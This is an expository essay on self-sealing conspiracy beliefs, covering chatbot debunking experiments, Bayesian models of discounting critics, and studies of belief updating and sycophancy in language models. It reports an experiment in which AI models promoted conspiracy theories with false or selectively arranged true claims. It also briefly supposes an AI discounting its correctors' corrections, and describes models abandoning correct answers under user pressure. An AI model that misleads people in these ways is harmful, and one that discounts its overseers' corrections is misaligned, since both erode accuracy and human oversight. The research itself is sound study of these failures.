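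Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, did find a difference in favour of humans. In debates about COVID-19 conspiracy theories, belief fell by 7.9 points relative to a control group when participants thought their partner was an AI, and by 13.8 points when they thought it was a person. Participants also saw the supposed person as more neutral. Ballot and colleagues left out 87 people who doubted that their partner was human. Such people may be harder to persuade, though these 87 did not differ noticeably from the others in initial belief, age or education. Neither experiment supports the idea that the conversations work because believers are more receptive to machines than to people.

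A more direct test is to discredit the corrector first. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, had 2,144 Americans talk with ChatGPT about an economic misconception, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. Some first read that ChatGPT had learned from data skewed toward the party they opposed. The strongest version of this message also included a picture of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, with a politician from that party.

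This warning reduced the change in belief by 28%. People who saw it wrote more and argued more, rather than withdrawing from the conversation. So discrediting a corrector in advance does protect a belief, as Nguyen says, but in this case only partly. A single screen of text is much weaker than a community that repeats the warning for years, and views on tax cuts are rarely central to people's lives.

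### Beliefs tied to identity

Antisemitic conspiracy theories are a harder test, because they are centuries old and often go with prejudice. Rabb and colleagues studied 1,224 Americans who believed at least one. After a conversation with an AI, belief was 13.1 points lower than in a control group, a similar drop to that seen with other conspiracy theories. Just telling people that their belief was a dangerous conspiracy theory had far less effect. The conversation was somewhat less effective for people who believed the most antisemitic theories.

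About half of the effect remained a month later. Among people who had the conversation, average belief was 82 points beforehand, 67 just afterwards and 70 at the follow-up, so they had not returned to their old level of certainty. The effect shrank mostly because belief in the control group fell during that month.

*Accurate Information Can Substantially and Durably Increase Republicans Beliefs in Election Integrity* (2026) reports that several recent attempts to restore Americans' trust in elections with accurate information had largely failed, though its own succeeded. *Dialogues on Democracy* studied 1,802 Republicans who thought there had been fraud in the 2020 presidential election and found that conversations with an AI reduced this belief. It fell most among those who held it most strongly, perhaps in part because people near the top of a scale have more room to fall. Rabb and colleagues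 found the reverse pattern.

Some of these changes extend to theories that weren't discussed. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* describes an experiment in the days after the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump. Some Democrats thought the attempt was faked, and some Republicans thought it was an inside job. Talking to an AI reduced such beliefs. When a second attempt took place two months later, people who had talked to the AI were half as likely as the others to believe conspiracy theories about it.

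### When the AI argues for the conspiracy

These results would be less reassuring if people moved toward whatever an articulate chatbot told them. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had an AI argue for or against it.

In the first of four studies, which used a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards, participants' belief in a conspiracy theory rose by 13.6 points when the AI argued for it and fell by 12.1 points when the AI argued against it, but the difference in size was not statistically significant. Participants rated the AI as more informative and its arguments as stronger when it promoted the theory, although about a quarter of the checkable claims it made in doing so were false. The ordinary version of GPT-4o was about as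 persuasive in both directions.

The truth had some advantages. Belief changes of 40 points or more were more than twice as common when the AI argued against the theory as when it argued for it. When the researchers told the AI to use only accurate arguments, it reduced belief about as much as before, but when it promoted a theory it raised belief less than before, by 4.6 points. Some of that rise came from true statements that the AI selected and arranged to mislead. In the fourth study, the newer model GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the conspiracy even when told to promote it, while three rival models usually complied.

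After the conversations that promoted a theory, participants had a second conversation in which they learned that the AI had misled them and saw its false claims corrected. In the first study, belief then fell by 19.2 points, to below its level before the first conversation. These new beliefs were clearly open to correction, but they were only minutes old. People had not yet defended them to anyone, made friends through them or learned to distrust their critics.

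The experiment changes what the earlier ones can show. Believers who give way to a good argument are open to argument, but they may not be able to tell a sound argument from a false one. People can rarely check a chatbot's claims while they are talking to it, so whether a conversation makes them more accurate depends heavily on the corrector.

### Who gave up the belief, and who never took part

Most believers whose confidence in their theory fell did not give it up. In Costello and colleagues' first study, 27.4% of the people who discussed their theory with the AI ended below the midpoint of the scale, meaning they thought the theory was more likely to be false than true, compared with 2.4% of the control group. In Ballot and colleagues' study, only 12% fell below the midpoint when they knew they were talking to an AI, and 18% when they thought they were talking to a person.

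Even a partial change is evidence against self-sealing, because contrary evidence shouldn't lower confidence in a fully self-sealing belief at all. Moving from near certainty to a strong suspicion may also be reasonable after eight minutes with an unfamiliar source. Sunstein and Vermeule's picture of people with too few good sources fits most of these participants better than Nguyen's picture of people whom evidence can't persuade.

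Some believers may still fit Nguyen's picture. Costello and colleagues looked for groups that responded differently and estimated that belief fell in every one, by 6.6 to 20.5 points, but even a small group's average can hide people who did not change. The "street epistemologist" study found no effect among the most conspiracy-minded participants, and some signs that their beliefs grew stronger. It also excluded anyone who agreed completely with their theory.

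The largest gap in the evidence concerns people who never had the conversation. Costello and colleagues recruited paid online survey takers, and note that believers who are active in conspiracy groups might respond differently. Boissin and colleagues began with 8,274 recruits, of whom 1,997 finished the study. More people dropped out when they expected an expert (47.5%) than when they expected an AI (42.7%), so the label may have affected who stayed even though it did not affect how much their beliefs changed.

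Believers who refuse to talk to critics don't have to answer their evidence. Outside an experiment, nobody pays believers to spend eight minutes with a critic, and their friends may advise against it. Rabb and colleagues, who have opened a debunking chatbot to the public, warn that believers could come to see such chatbots as part of the conspiracy.

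## Can a reasoner with no motives seal itself off?

People who decide that a chatbot belongs to the conspiracy may do so out of pride, fear or loyalty to their friends. But a reasoner could also distrust its critics solely because of what it already believes. We can see how far this can go by imagining a reasoner, either a person or a computer program, that has no wishes about what is true and follows the laws of probability exactly.

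Such a reasoner revises its beliefs by Bayes' rule. The rule starts from the prior, which is the probability the reasoner gave a claim before seeing some evidence, and adjusts it according to how well the claim predicted that evidence:

odds of H after seeing E = odds of H before × P(E | H) / P(E | not H)

The odds of H are the probability that H is true divided by the probability that it is false. P(E | H) is the probability of seeing the evidence E if H is true, and P(E | not H) is the probability of seeing it if H is false. Evidence supports whichever possibility made it more likely, and leaves the odds unchanged if it was equally likely either way.

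### When a denial counts as evidence

Suppose the reasoner thinks there is a 0.50 chance of a plot in a government office. It thinks the officials would deny the plot with probability 0.90 if there is one, but only 0.30 if there isn't, because innocent officials might ignore the rumour. When the officials deny it, the odds of a plot rise from 1 to 3, and the probability from 0.50 to 0.75. The denial has strengthened the belief, as it did for the person with the supposedly angry friend, and the reasoner has made no mistake.

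With the same numbers, silence would have lowered the probability of a plot to 0.125, because the officials stay silent with probability 0.10 if there is a plot and 0.70 if there isn't. If we average the two possible updated probabilities, weighting them by the chance of a denial and the chance of silence, we get the starting value of 0.50. The average equals the starting value whatever numbers we choose. A reasoner that follows Bayes' rule therefore can't expect every possible outcome to raise its confidence, so someone who takes a denial as a sign of guilt and silence as a sign of a cover-up has broken the rule.

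In *Conspiracy Theories and Evidential Self-Insulation*, Napolitano doubts that evidence which seems to count against a plot can ever support its existence, since that evidence would have to be more likely if the plot were real than if it weren't. Whether a denial meets this condition depends on how innocent people behave. Nearly everyone denies a serious public accusation, guilty or not, so such a denial is weak evidence either way. Denying something nobody has alleged is more suspicious.

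### Strong beliefs

A strong prior can make even a perfect reasoner look stubborn. Brody (2022), in *Noise, Fake News, and Tenacious Bayesians*, imagines someone choosing between two possibilities, numbered 0 and 1. A report gives the correct number plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.2. If the report reads 0.73, someone who thought both possibilities equally likely should be 99.7% sure that the answer is 1.

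By the same formula, someone who started out 99.9999% sure of 0 should still be 99.97% sure of it. Brody calls such people "tenacious Bayesians". But they eventually change their minds if good evidence keeps arriving. A second report of 0.73, with independent noise, would lower this person's confidence to 91%, and a third would lower it to 3%. Only someone who started with a prior of exactly 1, meaning complete certainty, would never update.

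### Dividing the blame for a failed prediction

Evidence seldom bears on a belief as directly as Brody's reports do. Most predictions also rest on auxiliary hypotheses, so when a prediction fails, it isn't obvious what to give up. In the early nineteenth century, astronomers knew that Uranus did not quite follow the orbit that Newton's theory of gravity predicted. Either the theory was wrong or something else was pulling on the planet. Urbain Le Verrier and John Couch Adams each calculated that the gravity of an unknown planet could explain the difference, and astronomers soon found that planet, Neptune.

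The philosopher Michael Strevens worked out how Bayes' rule divides the blame in such cases. Gershman (2018), in *How to never be wrong*, applies the result to psychology. Let *h* be the core belief and *a* the auxiliary hypothesis. Suppose that together they rule out what the reasoner then observes, and that every other combination fits the observation perfectly. The new probability of the core belief is:

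P(*h* | observation) = P(*h*) × [1 − P(*a* | *h*)] / [1 − P(*a* | *h*) × P(*h*)]

Here P(*a* | *h*) is the probability of the auxiliary hypothesis if the core belief is true. The observation rules out only the combination in which *h* and *a* are both true, so the reasoner keeps the relative probabilities of the other combinations unchanged. The core belief always loses some probability, but it loses less if it was strong and the auxiliary hypothesis was weak. A core belief with a probability of 0.90 falls to 0.78 if P(*a* | *h*) was 0.60, and to 0.31 if it was 0.95.

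Gershman stresses that this protection comes from the arithmetic, not from motivated reasoning. But it depends on the assumption that the alternatives fit the observation perfectly. If the reasoner's best excuse explains the failure badly, the core belief should lose more probability. People do seem to like explanations that leave nothing to chance. In one experiment, four-year-olds who saw a cause work only some of the time inferred that something hidden was blocking it.

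### A critic who may be dishonest

The auxiliary hypothesis that the critic is honest is especially important for correction. Suppose a reasoner is 90% confident in a belief and thinks there is a 60% chance that a critic is honest. An honest critic objects to a true belief 5% of the time and to a false one 95% of the time. The effect of an objection depends on how the reasoner expects a dishonest critic to behave.

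A bad critic might guess, and object half the time. The probability of an objection is then 0.60 × 0.05 + 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.23 if the belief is true, and 0.60 × 0.95 + 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.77 if it is false. By Bayes' rule, one objection lowers confidence in the belief to 0.73. A bad critic might instead be hostile, and object 95% of the time whether or not the belief is true. The table shows what happens in each case as the same critic keeps objecting.

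| Objections so far | Belief (bad critics guess) | Trust in the critic (bad critics guess) | Belief (bad critics are hostile) | Trust in the critic (bad critics are hostile) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 0.59 | 0.36 | 0.78 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.78 | 0.13 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.13 |

If bad critics guess, the reasoner at first becomes suspicious of the critic. But a guessing critic would sometimes agree by luck, so a long run of objections makes guessing an unlikely explanation. The reasoner then trusts the critic again and gives up the belief.

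If bad critics are hostile, the reasoner's confidence in the belief never falls below 0.78. A hostile critic would produce the same run of objections as an honest critic faced with a false belief, so the reasoner can't use the run to distinguish the two cases. The run rules out only the possibility that the belief is true and the critic honest, which had a probability of 0.54. Of the remaining 0.46, the reasoner had given 0.36 to a true belief with a hostile critic, and 0.36 divided by 0.46 is 0.78. Strevens's formula gives the same answer.

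This reasoner has no motives and has followed Bayes' rule throughout, but it has sealed its belief off from one critic just by expecting a certain kind of dishonesty. An AI system that has learned to expect systematic errors from the people correcting it might discount their corrections in the same way.

The example also limits the claim by Poth and Dolega (2022), in *Bayesian Belief Protection*, that a belief system whose predictions repeatedly fail must eventually fall. They argue that the core belief loses some probability each time. In the example, every objection does lower the belief's probability, but by less and less, and the total loss stays small. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) describes a more general result by the economists Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz. Two Bayesian reasoners who see the same endless series of signals will normally come to agree if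 they are sure how the truth produces those signals, but they may never agree if they are even slightly unsure.

### How the reasoner could get out

More objections from the same critic won't help, but objections from other critics might. If three different critics each raised an objection, and the reasoner judged their honesty separately, starting with a 0.60 probability that each was honest, its confidence in the belief would fall from 0.90 to 0.80, 0.63 and then 0.42. This holds even if dishonest critics are hostile. A theory that puts all the critics in the same plot removes this safeguard, because they then count as a single critic, but a large plot should have a lower prior probability than a small one.

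The reasoner could also test the critic on a question whose answer it already knows. Gershman gives an example from physics in the 1920s, when the laboratories of Ernest Rutherford and Hans Pettersson disagreed about whether certain experiments released particles. Assistants looked for the particles by watching for flashes on a screen. Rutherford's colleague James Chadwick showed that Pettersson's assistants reported just as many flashes when no particles could have been there. That test showed the observers were unreliable, but a critic who passed such a test would earn more trust. If the reasoner's trust in the critic rose to 0.95 before the critic objected, repeated objections could lower the belief to 0.31.

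Both ways out depend on the reasoner having some source that it doesn't already suspect.

### Do people reason like this?

Beliefs about researchers' honesty could also explain the experiment in which students read two studies of the death penalty. Someone who suspects researchers of distorting their results can treat an unwelcome study mainly as evidence of bias. Gershman describes work by Jern and colleagues showing that two people who read the same studies could even shift their beliefs in opposite directions without either breaking Bayes' rule. Such a response could be rational, although the later experiments found that people usually do not respond this way.

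Dorfman, Gershman and colleagues tested the idea more directly by changing what people believed about a hidden cause. Participants played prospectors choosing between two mines, each with a fixed chance of producing gold or rocks. Some heard that a rich tycoon would sometimes secretly replace a mine's contents with gold, and others heard that a bandit would sometimes replace them with rocks. Because a tycoon never leaves rocks, rocks are stronger evidence about the mine when people expect a tycoon than when they expect a bandit. People did learn more from rocks when they expected a tycoon. But they also had an overall bias toward optimism, which the story about the tycoon or bandit didn't explain.

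Motives probably matter too. In an experiment by Eil and Rao, people who learned how they ranked in intelligence and looks gave less weight to bad news than to good news. Those who thought they ranked near the bottom were willing to pay not to learn their rank. This is hard to explain unless the news itself would hurt, so doubts about its accuracy were probably not the only reason people discounted it. The philosopher Eric Mandelbaum argues that people resist some evidence because it threatens their self-image.

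Gershman accepts that motivated reasoning could explain many of the same findings, and that people almost certainly do not follow Bayes' rule exactly. A proper test would have to measure people's priors and the explanations they are considering before showing them the evidence. When Gershman wrote, nobody had done this systematically.

### Trapped priors

The ideal reasoner at least perceives the critic's objections correctly. In people, an expectation can influence the perception that ought to correct it. White wine dyed red, for example, tastes like red wine to many people. If this influence is strong enough, experience may fail to correct a belief. Some writers call such a belief a trapped prior.

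Someone with a severe fear of dogs might meet a calm one and expect the experience to be a 9 on a scale of how frightening it is, from 0 to 10. Without that expectation, it would be a 2. If their mind gives the expectation four times as much weight as the dog's actual behaviour, the experience feels like (4 × 9 + 1 × 2) / 5 = 7.6, and a friendly dog bounding over looks like an attack.

If this is all that happens, the fear still fades, though more slowly than it should, because 7.6 is less than 9. If 7.6 becomes the new expectation, the next calm dog feels like 6.5 and the one after that like 5.6.

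The person stays trapped only if they also learn from the experience in the wrong way. Perhaps they remember each dog only as frightening or safe, with the dividing line at 5. The calm dog, at 7.6, then counts as frightening, and meeting others like it will never lower the expectation. This person has counted the expectation twice, first when it shaped the experience and again when they used the experience to confirm it. That breaks Bayes' rule but doesn't require a wish to be afraid. This error would also explain why starting with something milder can help. If a puppy in a cage has an expected fear of 4 and an actual fear of 1, it feels like 3.4, which counts as safe.

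Experiments on pain have found something similar. *Hacking the Predictive Mind* describes one in which participants learned to associate geometric shapes with pictures of high or low thermometer readings. The experimenters then showed them a shape before applying heat to their skin. The heat was always equally strong, but participants felt more pain when they expected more heat, and that pain reinforced the expectation. The shapes also affected bodily responses and pain-related brain activity, so participants weren't just giving the answers they thought the experimenters wanted.

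Yazdanpanah, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Social information creates self-fulfilling prophecies in judgments of pain*, left out the training and relied on other people's supposed opinions. They showed 111 participants ten dots, which they presented as earlier participants' ratings of what was about to happen but had generated at random. Participants then felt heat on their arm, watched a video of someone in pain, or rotated shapes in their mind, and rated the pain or effort.

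High dots led people to expect more pain or effort and to report more of it afterwards, even when the heat, video or task was equally intense. The effect weakened somewhat over three days of testing but remained substantial, although the dots had never predicted anything. Yazdanpanah and colleagues explain that if expectations only coloured people's experiences, people would still unlearn them, but more slowly, as in the example of the dogs. For the bias to last, people must also learn less from experiences that contradict their expectations, as the participants did. Wishful thinking can't easily explain why people continued to feel more pain after seeing high dots, since few people want more pain.

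### Is a self-sealing belief irrational?

If a perfect reasoner can discount its critics, perhaps self-sealing isn't a fault. The philosopher Brian Keeley similarly argued in 1999 that because real conspirators plant false evidence, people who believe a conspiracy theory can reasonably suppose that some of the evidence against it is false. If investigators had dropped the Watergate theory at the first contrary evidence, they might never have uncovered the truth. But Keeley thought people should give up such a theory once it required them to distrust too many people and institutions.

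Napolitano replies that it can be reasonable to resist some evidence but never all of it. A Bayesian reasoner can ignore every piece of evidence only if it is already certain of its belief, or if every piece is equally likely whether or not the belief is true. Nobody could rationally be certain of a secret plot. The other condition holds only for a theory too vague to make predictions, such as the claim that somebody was behind the 11 September 2001 attacks and is hiding the truth. A theory that officials brought down the towers with explosives predicts that investigators will find explosive residue. If they find too little, the believer has to lower their confidence or invent a new excuse.

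Napolitano also counts a belief as fully insulated if evidence can lower it to a certain level but no further. The belief that never fell below 0.78 would qualify, but only if evidence other than the critic's objections couldn't lower it further either. Someone who thinks drug companies are hiding that acupuncture cures most diseases can test the claim by trying acupuncture the next time they have flu. Few people can test the rubble of a building, though, and the investigators who did may already be among the alleged conspirators. The more of a person's evidence comes from alleged conspirators, the closer that person can reasonably come to the full insulation that Napolitano rules out.

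Other philosophers, called particularists, want to judge each conspiracy theory on its own evidence, and they think self-sealing is ill-founded as a general complaint about such theories. They argue that critics use "self-sealing" in a weak and a strong sense. In the weak sense, believers resist some evidence and could always invent another excuse, but the same is true of scientists. In the strong sense, no evidence ever changes a believer's mind. That would be irrational, but particularists say critics have mostly used anecdotes to support the claim that this happens, and the experiments in which people talked to GPT-4 Turbo count against it.

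Napolitano defines a way of holding a belief, so the argument still works even if few believers fit the definition. But if few do, the argument gives little reason to distrust a theory just because people call it a conspiracy theory.

Boudry (2022), in *Why We Should Be Suspicious of Conspiracy Theories*, defends a more general suspicion, arguing that a theory is unfounded if it can survive only by making the conspirators impossibly clever and powerful, and that nearly all popular conspiracy theories have reached this point. Particularists answer that real plots, such as the FBI's secret campaign against political activists, needed no such powers, and that whether a theory needs them depends on its details.

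*Genuine Generalism* (2025) defines conspiracy theories as theories that the testimony of better-informed people undermines. That testimony is a good reason to reject them if those people deserve trust, but a believer who thinks the experts are hostile will dispute that they do. *Subcategory Generalism about Conspiracy Theories* (Noordhof, 2025) takes a middle position and identifies four features that count against any conspiracy theory that has them.

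Poth and Dolega give conditions under which someone may protect a belief. Following Strevens, they distinguish "glorious" from "desperate" rescues. A person may blame an auxiliary hypothesis rather than the core belief if the core belief is more probable, and past evidence should determine how probable each one is. People who suspected a conspiracy behind the Watergate break-in explained the Nixon administration's denials by supposing there was a cover-up, which Nixon's tapes later confirmed.

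By contrast, some people believe that Bill Gates planned the COVID-19 pandemic to implant microchips through vaccines. A photograph of Gates receiving a vaccine seems to count against this, but a believer could suppose that Gates had bribed the nurse to inject him with salt water instead. If health workers have a much better track record than the theory, this is a desperate attempt to save the theory.

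These conditions help with clear cases, but they depend on how people read past evidence. A believer may think that health workers have a poor record. Poth and Dolega also accept that many glorious rescues may have looked desperate at first, and that the difference may become clear only with time. After Neptune's discovery, Le Verrier tried to explain an oddity in Mercury's orbit with another unseen planet, which he called Vulcan. Several astronomers reported seeing it, and Le Verrier died believing in it. Einstein's theory of general relativity later explained Mercury's orbit without an extra planet.

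## Do language models hold on to an answer once they have given it?

People often disagree about how strong the evidence is, which makes it hard to settle how far someone should change their mind. But researchers can test one consequence of Bayes' rule without resolving such disagreements, and some have used it to look for entrenched beliefs in language models.

### Predictable changes of mind

A reasoner that follows Bayes' rule can't predict, on average, the direction of its own next update. Suppose a forecaster gives a bill a 60% chance of passing, but expects to put the chance at 70% after tomorrow's news. Whatever justifies that expectation is already a reason to say 70% today. Mathematicians call this the martingale property:

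E[*b*′ − *b* | *b*] = 0

Here *b* is the reasoner's current belief, *b*′ is its belief after the update, and E[… | *b*] is the average over all cases that start from the same belief. This is why the average stayed at 0.50 in the example of the accused officials.

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turned the property into a measurement. They collected a model's beliefs before and after reasoning about many questions, and fitted a straight line:

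*b*′ − *b* = β₀ + β₁*b* + error

The Martingale Score is the estimate of β₁, which should be close to zero for a Bayesian reasoner. A positive score means that beliefs tend to move further in the direction they already leaned, and a negative score means that they tend to move in the opposite direction. With a score of 0.10, for example, a belief that starts at 0.9 moves 0.08 further upward, on average, than one that starts at 0.1.

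The six models tested included GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1. A separate model read each step of their reasoning and rated the belief expressed in that step from 0 to 1. The table gives the average scores when the models wrote a chain of thought.

| Question | Source | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Will this event happen? | The forecasting sites Metaculus and Polymarket | 0.037 |
| Should the conference accept this paper? | Submissions to an AI conference, with their reviews | 0.086 |
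| Is this opinion right? | A Reddit forum where people invite others to change their view | 0.103 |

The score was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, type of question and instructions. Each score covers a single step of reasoning, so the drift could add up over a long chain of thought. Instructions made little difference, with an average score of 0.082 for prompts to stick to the first view and 0.072 for prompts to think critically. However, when two copies of a model debated a forecasting question, none of the scores differed significantly from zero.

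On the forecasting questions, set-ups with higher scores tended to make worse forecasts. A typical set-up with a score of 0.04 did worse than always answering 50%, while set-ups with scores near zero did slightly better than always answering 50%. He et al. did not establish the same link for paper reviews, perhaps because conference decisions are unreliable.

A model can get a positive score without changing its view if it opens cautiously and states its conclusion firmly at the end, because it will seem to have become more certain. The score also measures only drift toward the starting view. A completely sealed belief could pass the test, because it never moves and a change of zero is consistent with the martingale property.

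Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, had two small models answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly, with all their earlier answers in view. They read the models' answer probabilities directly, without using a separate judge. A model learns nothing new from its own answers, so its probabilities shouldn't shift on average. In one of the models, Llama-3.1-8B, they drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled.

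The model often settled on a wrong answer. On a set of common-sense questions, the answer it favoured over a whole sequence was correct 50% of the time, compared with 78% when Kim and colleagues asked the question once. The unusual format may explain some of the drop. Accuracy returned to 78% when the sequence began with five answers the model had given independently of one another.

### Tests that can't fail

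A reasoner can also protect a belief by testing it only where it is likely to hold. In 1960 the psychologist Peter Wason told people that the numbers 2-4-6 fitted a hidden rule, and asked them to discover it by proposing other triples. The rule was that the numbers increase. Someone who guesses "each number is two more than the last" and tests 8-10-12 will hear "yes", but that triple fits both rules. Testing 1-5-20 would have exposed the mistake, because it also gets a "yes" but doesn't fit the guess.

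Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to Falsify*, gave a version of this task to eleven models, counting three twice because they ran both with and without a chain of thought. Each had up to 45 turns to find the rule. Following Wason, they divided the number of tests that conflicted with the model's current guess by the number that fitted it. In Wason's experiment, this ratio was 1.79 among people whose first announced rule was correct and 0.24 among the others. For the models it ranged from 0.14 to 0.72, so all of them ran more tests that fitted their guess than tests that conflicted with it. The models found the rule in 6% to 73% of games, and those with higher ratios generally found it more often.

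A low ratio isn't always a sign of bias. The psychologists Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha pointed out in 1987 that testing an example that fits the guess can still refute it if the true rule is narrower. Someone who guesses "increasing numbers" when the rule is "increasing by two" will find out that the guess is wrong by testing 1-5-20. This is less of a problem for Jhaveri and colleagues, who mostly used broad rules. But in their results, turning on chain of thought raised Qwen3-32B's success from 33% to 41% while its ratio fell from 0.50 to 0.14, so success doesn't depend only on choosing conflicting tests.

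Two techniques psychologists had developed for people also helped the models. In one, the model was prompted to pick a property of its last triple and construct a triple with the opposite property. In the other, it was prompted to find two rules, one for the triples that fit and one for those that don't, so a "no" became an example of the second rule. Among the models that wrote a chain of thought, the average success rate rose from 42% to 56%. Models that answered directly gained little or nothing.

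Training could make the habit last. The researchers trained the small model Qwen3-8B on transcripts in which it followed the first technique, then gave it competition mathematics problems. Whenever it failed, they told it its answer was wrong and let it try again, up to five times. It eventually solved 60% of the problems in one set, compared with 33% before training. A larger model improved less, and its gains were not statistically significant.

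### Rising confidence in debates

In a debate, a model faces objections that it did not choose. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) staged 60 three-round policy debates among ten models. After each speech, the model that gave it placed a private bet from 0 to 100 on its chance of winning. The average bet rose from 72.9 after the opening speeches, before either side had read the other's case, to 77.7 after the rebuttals and 83.3 after the closing speeches. In 61.7% of the debates, both sides' final bets were 75 or higher.

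A model might reasonably expect to beat a weaker opponent, so Prasad and Nguyen also had models debate copies of themselves. Confidence still rose, from 64.1 to 75.2. When Prasad and Nguyen told the models they had exactly a 50% chance of winning, the average bet rose from 50.0 to 57.1.

The order of the speeches may explain some of this. Each model bet just after writing a speech, before its opponent had replied, so it had always read one more speech for its own side than for the other. But its opponent was in the same position, and a careful debater would have allowed for that. The models were also betting on who would win, so their bets are clearer evidence of an advocate's overconfidence than of an entrenched belief about the policy.

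### When new data arrive

The models in He and colleagues' experiments mostly reasoned about information they already had. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (Akke, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when new results keep arriving. Five frontier models proposed batches of experiments on proteins, chemical reactions and other problems, saw the results and then proposed further batches. A separate model estimated the five models' beliefs from their reasoning.

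This time the Martingale Scores were negative for every model and every dataset. The models overreacted to new results, especially the first batch. This held whether the prompt gave the real chemical names, which might have triggered strong prior beliefs, or meaningless labels.

Akke and colleagues also corrected the score for imprecise measurement of the starting belief, which makes even a rational reasoner seem to overreact. The models still overreacted after the correction. Imprecise measurement can't explain He and colleagues' positive scores either, because it pushes scores down.

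The models gave up their earlier beliefs easily but depended too much on the first results they saw. They mentioned exploring new options in 92% of their reasoning texts, yet chose experiments close to those already listed in their context. Removing the list made them explore again.

Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *BayesBench*, used a simpler task. They asked seven models from the older Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families to predict the next flip of a biased coin after seeing 100 flips. Someone who starts with no idea of the bias and sees *h* heads in *t* flips should put the chance of heads at (1 + *h*)/(2 + *t*), which is 74.5% after 75 heads in 100 flips. Smaller models often stayed too close to 50%, while larger ones often moved too far toward 0 or 100%.

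A larger or newer model therefore does not necessarily update well. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) reports inaccurate updates across model families and release years. Something closer to entrenchment may return in long interactions. In the games described in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026), models at first updated roughly as Bayes' rule requires, but their updates became smaller and less accurate as play continued.

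Models can recognise that evidence weakens a conclusion and keep the conclusion anyway. *DERELAB* (2026) tests reasoning in which a new fact can overturn an earlier inference, as when someone concludes that a bird can fly and then learns that it is a penguin. GPT-5-mini correctly identified 95.4% of the facts that weakened a conclusion, but correctly judged whether the conclusion still followed only 20.3% of the time.

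### First answers and outside advice

The same model can be both stubborn and easily swayed. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) separated the two tendencies in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*. Working mostly with Google's Gemma 3 12B, they asked the model which of two latitudes belonged to a given city. They then told it that a fictitious second model, with a stated accuracy between 50% and 100%, had agreed or disagreed, or they withheld the second model's answer.

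In half the trials the model could see its first answer when it made its final choice, and in the other half the researchers had replaced it with "xx". Hiding the answer removes all memory of it, which is impossible with a human participant.

| Condition | Changed its answer when the first answer was hidden | Changed its answer when the first answer was visible |
|---|---|---|
| All types of advice | 32.5% | 13.1% |
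| Opposing advice only | 85.0% | 39.2% |
| All types, with the first answer attributed to another model | 31.3% | 33.2% |

Seeing its own answer made the model much less likely to change it. When the researchers replaced its answer to a very easy question with a wrong one, the model usually corrected the mistake, so it was not simply copying. As the last row shows, the preference vanished when they said the answer had come from a different model. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) reports a related pattern in ten frontier models, which rated work more favourably when they had just produced it.

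But opposing advice lowered the model's confidence too much. Suppose the model is 75% sure of an answer and an adviser with 70% accuracy disagrees. By Bayes' rule, its confidence should fall to about 56%, so it should keep its answer. When its first answer was hidden, the model's confidence fell on average by 2.58 times as much as the rule required, which in this example would take it down to about 27%. Supporting advice had close to the correct effect. Confirmation bias should give too much weight to agreement, not to criticism, so Kumaran and colleagues found no such bias in this task.

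The two errors partly cancelled out. After opposing advice, the model's confidence was on average 30 percentage points too low when its first answer was hidden, but about 9 points too high when the answer was visible. Someone who measured only the final confidence could have mistaken the combined effect for a single small bias.

### Sycophancy

Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user against the evidence, is nearly the opposite of self-sealing, because the model gives too much weight to a user's corrections, even wrong ones. But a model that accepts one kind of objection may still resist another.

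Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, tested eleven frontier models. Each model judged whether the narrator of a short story had acted wrongly, then received a reply from a supposed user. For comparison, the researchers replayed the conversation without the reply. When the user stated the opposite opinion fairly confidently, GPT-5-mini's rate of changing its verdict rose by 38.1 percentage points, but a mild challenge that offered no opinion raised it by only 4.7. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the increases were 13.1 and 21.7 points, and neither reply affected Claude Opus 5. Across models, the ranking for one kind of reply was almost unrelated to the ranking for the other.

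Verdicts changed far more often when the model was already uncertain, meaning that its answers had varied when it was asked the same question several times. Changing an uncertain verdict could be sensible, but these were moral questions, with no answer key to check the changes against. On arithmetic problems, which have right answers, one model recalculated under pressure and corrected itself, while another abandoned correct answers without showing any calculation.

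Huang and Zhang also ran a test similar to the human experiments in which explaining a belief made it harder to remove. They inserted a verdict, with or without a written rationale, into the conversation as the model's own earlier reply. The rationale made the model less likely to change its verdict when simply asked again. When the user gave an opposing opinion, however, the rationale reduced the user's influence by only 3.1 percentage points on average. Filler text of the same length, which claimed careful thought but gave no argument, had much of the same effect, so the content of the explanation seems to have mattered little for most of these models.

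Giving way under pressure does harm when a model abandons a correct answer for a wrong one. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) reports that two small models did this 42% to 43% of the time when pressured, but replaced wrong answers with correct ones only 12% to 14% of the time. The comparison is slightly unfair, because a model that gives up a wrong answer may switch to another wrong one.

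Longer replies may help models correct their mistakes. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) tested small models on multiple-choice questions, then challenged their answers without giving any new information. When replies had to be short, the models that abandoned correct answers less often also corrected wrong ones less often. With longer replies, the two tendencies no longer went together, and in most settings models corrected wrong answers more often than they abandoned correct ones.

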